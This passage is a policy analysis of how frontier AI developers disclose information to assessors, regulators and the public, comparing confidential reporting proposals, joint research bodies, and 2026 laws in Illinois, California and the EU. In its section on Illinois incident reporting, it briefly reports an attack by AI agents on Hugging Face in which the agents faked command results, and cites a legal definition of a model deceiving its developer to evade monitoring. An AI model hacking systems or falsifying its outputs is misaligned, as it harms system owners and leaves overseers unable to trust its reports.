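An evaluator who has read the redacted passage can say whether it affects the conclusions, and the company can attest to any facts it is willing to confirm. These statements tell readers less than the passage itself would, but more than the company's label on the redaction.

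### The case for secrecy

Developers have good reasons for some redactions, so a law should not simply ban them all. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, warns in its report on third-party assessments that detailed documentation of a model's safeguards could help someone get round them. It also wants assessors to prove that they can keep information secure before they receive it, and it treats training data and model weights as intellectual property that developers need to protect. Protecting the weights also has a safety purpose, because someone who stole them could run the model without the developer's safeguards.

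The forum concludes that assessors should get only the minimum information necessary. But whoever decides what is necessary also decides what the assessor can find. In the Hugging Face inquiry, for example, the investigators got most of the relevant transcripts only after questioning OpenAI's first selection.

Some of the forum's other advice points towards broader and earlier access. The forum acknowledges that documents describe how a system is meant to work and may not show how it performs under stress. It also says that reviewing test methods is most valuable early on, when the developer can still change them, which is one of the main arguments for joint fact-finding.

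The developers' reasons for withholding information also apply much more strongly to publishing it than to showing it to a few people who must keep it confidential. For example, a jailbreak is more dangerous on a public website than in a secure office at a regulator.

### Telling a regulator in confidence

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes sending different information to different recipients. Only governments would learn how developers train their models, including details of current and upcoming training runs. Governments, other developers and independent experts would receive information about risks, harms and safeguards, including "near misses" in which nobody was harmed.

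Developers would receive this information only if they contributed their own. Any company that wants to learn from its rivals would then have a reason to take part, which should reduce innocent silence.

The two categories overlap, as Kolt and colleagues concede. A technique for making a model follow its developer's intentions is a safeguard, but it may also make the model more capable and therefore more valuable. A developer could call such a technique commercially sensitive and keep it from everyone except the government. Several of the people behind the proposal worked at Google DeepMind, so they knew something about what a developer might accept, and perhaps had a reason not to ask for more.

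The independent experts would come from universities and civil society, and would also advise governments on what developers should report. That would give people outside industry some influence over what developers are asked. But the experts need specialist knowledge and very good information security, and few victims of an AI incident have either. The public would depend on officials who are competent, independent and able to act on what they read. Kolt and colleagues warn that governments still have to build much of this capacity.

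### A permanent joint body

Developers or their critics may not trust a regulator, even one that learns everything. The two groups could instead set up a permanent institution together. According to the Consensus Building Institute, case-by-case joint fact-finding works well when a project has a clear focus, a fixed timescale and a local setting. It works less well when questions keep arising for years and no single company or project can answer or fund them all, which fairly describes frontier AI.

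The institute's main example is the Bats and Wind Energy Cooperative, which looks for ways to stop wind turbines from killing bats. Its members include federal agencies, state wildlife agencies, a bat conservation charity and the wind industry's trade association. They agree on a three-to-five-year research agenda, invite proposals, choose among them and review the results. The institute recommends that such bodies also have a coordinator everyone trusts, a scientific committee to review proposals and findings, a conflict-of-interest policy, and reliable funding.

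A body like this could make silence much easier to interpret. If its members agreed on a schedule of assessments, everyone would notice a missing report. It could also keep its own secure copies of evidence, which would have helped the critics who wanted the air pollution data years after the reanalysis. However, the institute has worked with several such bodies and presumably hopes to work with more, and it gives no evidence on how well the cooperative's findings held up. A research agenda of three to five years would also be far too slow for models that developers replace within months.

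Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, proposed something similar for AI. They saw a coordination problem in the existing arrangements, with too many developers, evaluators and regulators dealing with each other separately. For example, six developers, six evaluators and ten regulators would need 156 relationships between the groups, but only 22 if each organisation dealt with one central body. The consortium would coordinate evaluations, produce standards, and help organise the response when an evaluation found something dangerous.

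Evaluators were scarce when Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote. Their incomplete list from September 2023 has six organisations, and only one, the Alignment Research Center, had a developer among its known partners. That centre's evaluation team later became METR. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also complained that evaluators working with the leading developers seemed to study only extreme risks and neglect other large-scale harms, such as damage to financial systems.

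Nobody seems to have set up the consortium. Its members would have been developers and evaluators, so it could have become a club of people who already knew each other. The bat cooperative gives a seat to a charity that speaks for the bats, and a consortium on AI could reserve seats for consumer groups or for organisations that AI agents have hacked. It would still have no power over a developer that refused to join.

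### From invitations to duties

Legislators do have that power, and some have begun to use it. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813 and AB 1405, as CIO Dive reported. The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August. These laws require quite different things:

| Law | Who must disclose what, and to whom | What the public sees | Role for affected people |
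| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers open their materials to an auditor, and send the state a redacted audit report and summaries of risks from internal use. All frontier developers report serious incidents to the state | A summary and redacted copy of the audit, and anonymised information about incidents | They can report incidents, but can't sue under the Act |
| California SB 813 | State-approved assessors report on their methods and funding to a state agency and the legislature | The criteria for approval | The agency may consult groups that represent them |
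| California AB 1405 | Auditors give details about themselves to the agency, and their findings to the company they audited | A register of auditors | They can report an auditor's misconduct |
| EU AI Act | Developers give the Commission information when it asks, and the largest report serious incidents | A summary of each model's training data | Companies that build on a model can complain |

### Illinois requires an audit

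Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Starting in 2028, companies must hire an auditor every year if they have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes on the bill of 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate.

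This largely removes Dye's problem for the companies it covers. Each of them must have a report, so a missing one means the company is late or has broken the law. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Penalties of that size might not worry a company with billions in revenue, but the bad publicity could.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, a more generous standard than the Frontier Model Forum's minimum. The developer can make auditors read documents on its premises and stop them from taking notes or making copies. Auditors' pay cannot depend on the result, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. Accenture's commercial partnership with Anthropic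 might therefore disqualify it as an auditor, depending on how a court interprets "financial interest".

The audit is fairly narrow. The auditor has to report whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's safety rules, which include following a safety framework that the developer wrote itself. A company with a weak framework could follow it and pass. The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls but doesn't have to judge how dangerous its models are, which METR tried to do.

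The developer may redact the published report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep an unredacted copy for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years. State officials also get the redacted report, and if they ask for the full one, the same redactions can apply. Another provision exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public records requests, so legislators seem to have expected that officials would sometimes have one, but the audit rules give them no clear right to it. The auditor in Illinois may therefore see more than the government does, whereas Kolt and colleagues wanted governments to have the most access.

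The state gets some information that the public doesn't. Normally every three months, large developers must send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about such risks, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

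### Would Illinois have heard about Hugging Face?

Frontier developers must tell the state about a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The definition is narrow enough that the Hugging Face attack might not count. Three of the four types of incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the attack doesn't seem to have caused any of these. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents did fake some of their command results, so a prosecutor could argue that the attack qualified, but a developer could reply that the fakes were small experiments. The Medicare incident would be even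 harder to fit the definition.

Affected people can submit reports through the same system. Officials must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public, and they can't release individual reports under the state's public records law. Beginning in 2029, an annual report will give anonymised totals. These may show whether incidents are becoming more common, but the owner of a hacked server won't learn from them what happened. The incident rules also don't require the developer to tell the owner, although data-breach laws might in some cases.

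### California regulates the auditors

California already required large developers to publish safety frameworks. Its two new laws mostly cover who checks AI companies, not what the companies must reveal. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes SB 813 as a first-in-the-nation framework for independent assessments, but no developer has to use it. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states explicitly that the law does not require anyone to have an audit before developing or running an AI system.

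By 2028 a state agency must write criteria for approving "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending them. The agency has to consider conflicts of interest, technical skill and each organization's independence from the company it assesses. It must also convene working groups to help choose the standards and report their findings to the legislature.

This is the closest any of these laws comes to joint fact-finding, because people with different interests would help choose the methods before an assessment begins. But the law requires only engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts as members. Consumer, labour and civil society groups are among the bodies that the agency consults "as appropriate", so it could finish the work without giving them a seat. Members would set general standards but have no say in what an assessor asks a particular company.

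The working groups will have a difficult job. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most standards for managing AI risk predate frontier models and that scientists have not reached a stable consensus. Even a completely independent auditor may therefore have no good standard to apply.

Companies may also lack a reason to volunteer. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version of the bill would have required courts hearing injury lawsuits to presume that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the evidence showed otherwise. In the final law, an audit that followed the state's standards is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case. This makes it harder for companies to avoid liability by using a lenient assessor, but it also gives them less to gain from an honest one.

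AB 1405 is stricter about who can work as an auditor. Beginning in 2029, anyone who sells or carries out audits of compliance with California's AI laws must register, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors can't seek a job with a company while auditing it. Earlier drafts would also have barred them from joining the company for 12 months afterwards, but the summary of the final law doesn't mention this. The auditor gives the report to the company, and the summary mentions no duty to publish it. A voluntary study such as METR's work on research speed probably wouldn't count as an audit under the law, because METR wasn't checking compliance.

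### The Commission can ask for itself

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to hand over any information needed to check compliance, and can fine the developer for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers aren't enough, the Commission can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, with access that may include the source code. Fines can reach 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

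The Commission has made its first information requests under these powers. Unlike an embedded evaluator, it can choose its questions without negotiating a contract, and it doesn't need the company to invite it back. But it still has to know what to ask. The Act's rules mostly concern models that companies put on the European market, so officials may find it harder to learn about a model that a developer uses only internally.

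Officials also may not disclose trade secrets or other confidential information, so Europeans might learn that the Commission had questioned a developer about an incident but not what the developer answered. Businesses that build products on a model can file a complaint against its developer, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a risk. Neither route gives ordinary people a role in the investigation when an AI agent has taken their data.

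### A federal law could replace some of this

The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill pending in the US Congress, doesn't yet require anyone to disclose anything. If Congress passes a law of this kind, developers may be able to follow it instead of the Illinois rules, but only if its requirements for incident reports and independent audits are equivalent or stricter. Morrison Foerster notes that the frontier AI laws in California and New York don't require audits in the same way.

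Congress could also override state laws entirely and require less of developers. Or it could fill some of the gaps that Illinois left, for example by giving regulators a clear right to the unredacted audit and making developers warn the owner of any system that their agents have broken into.
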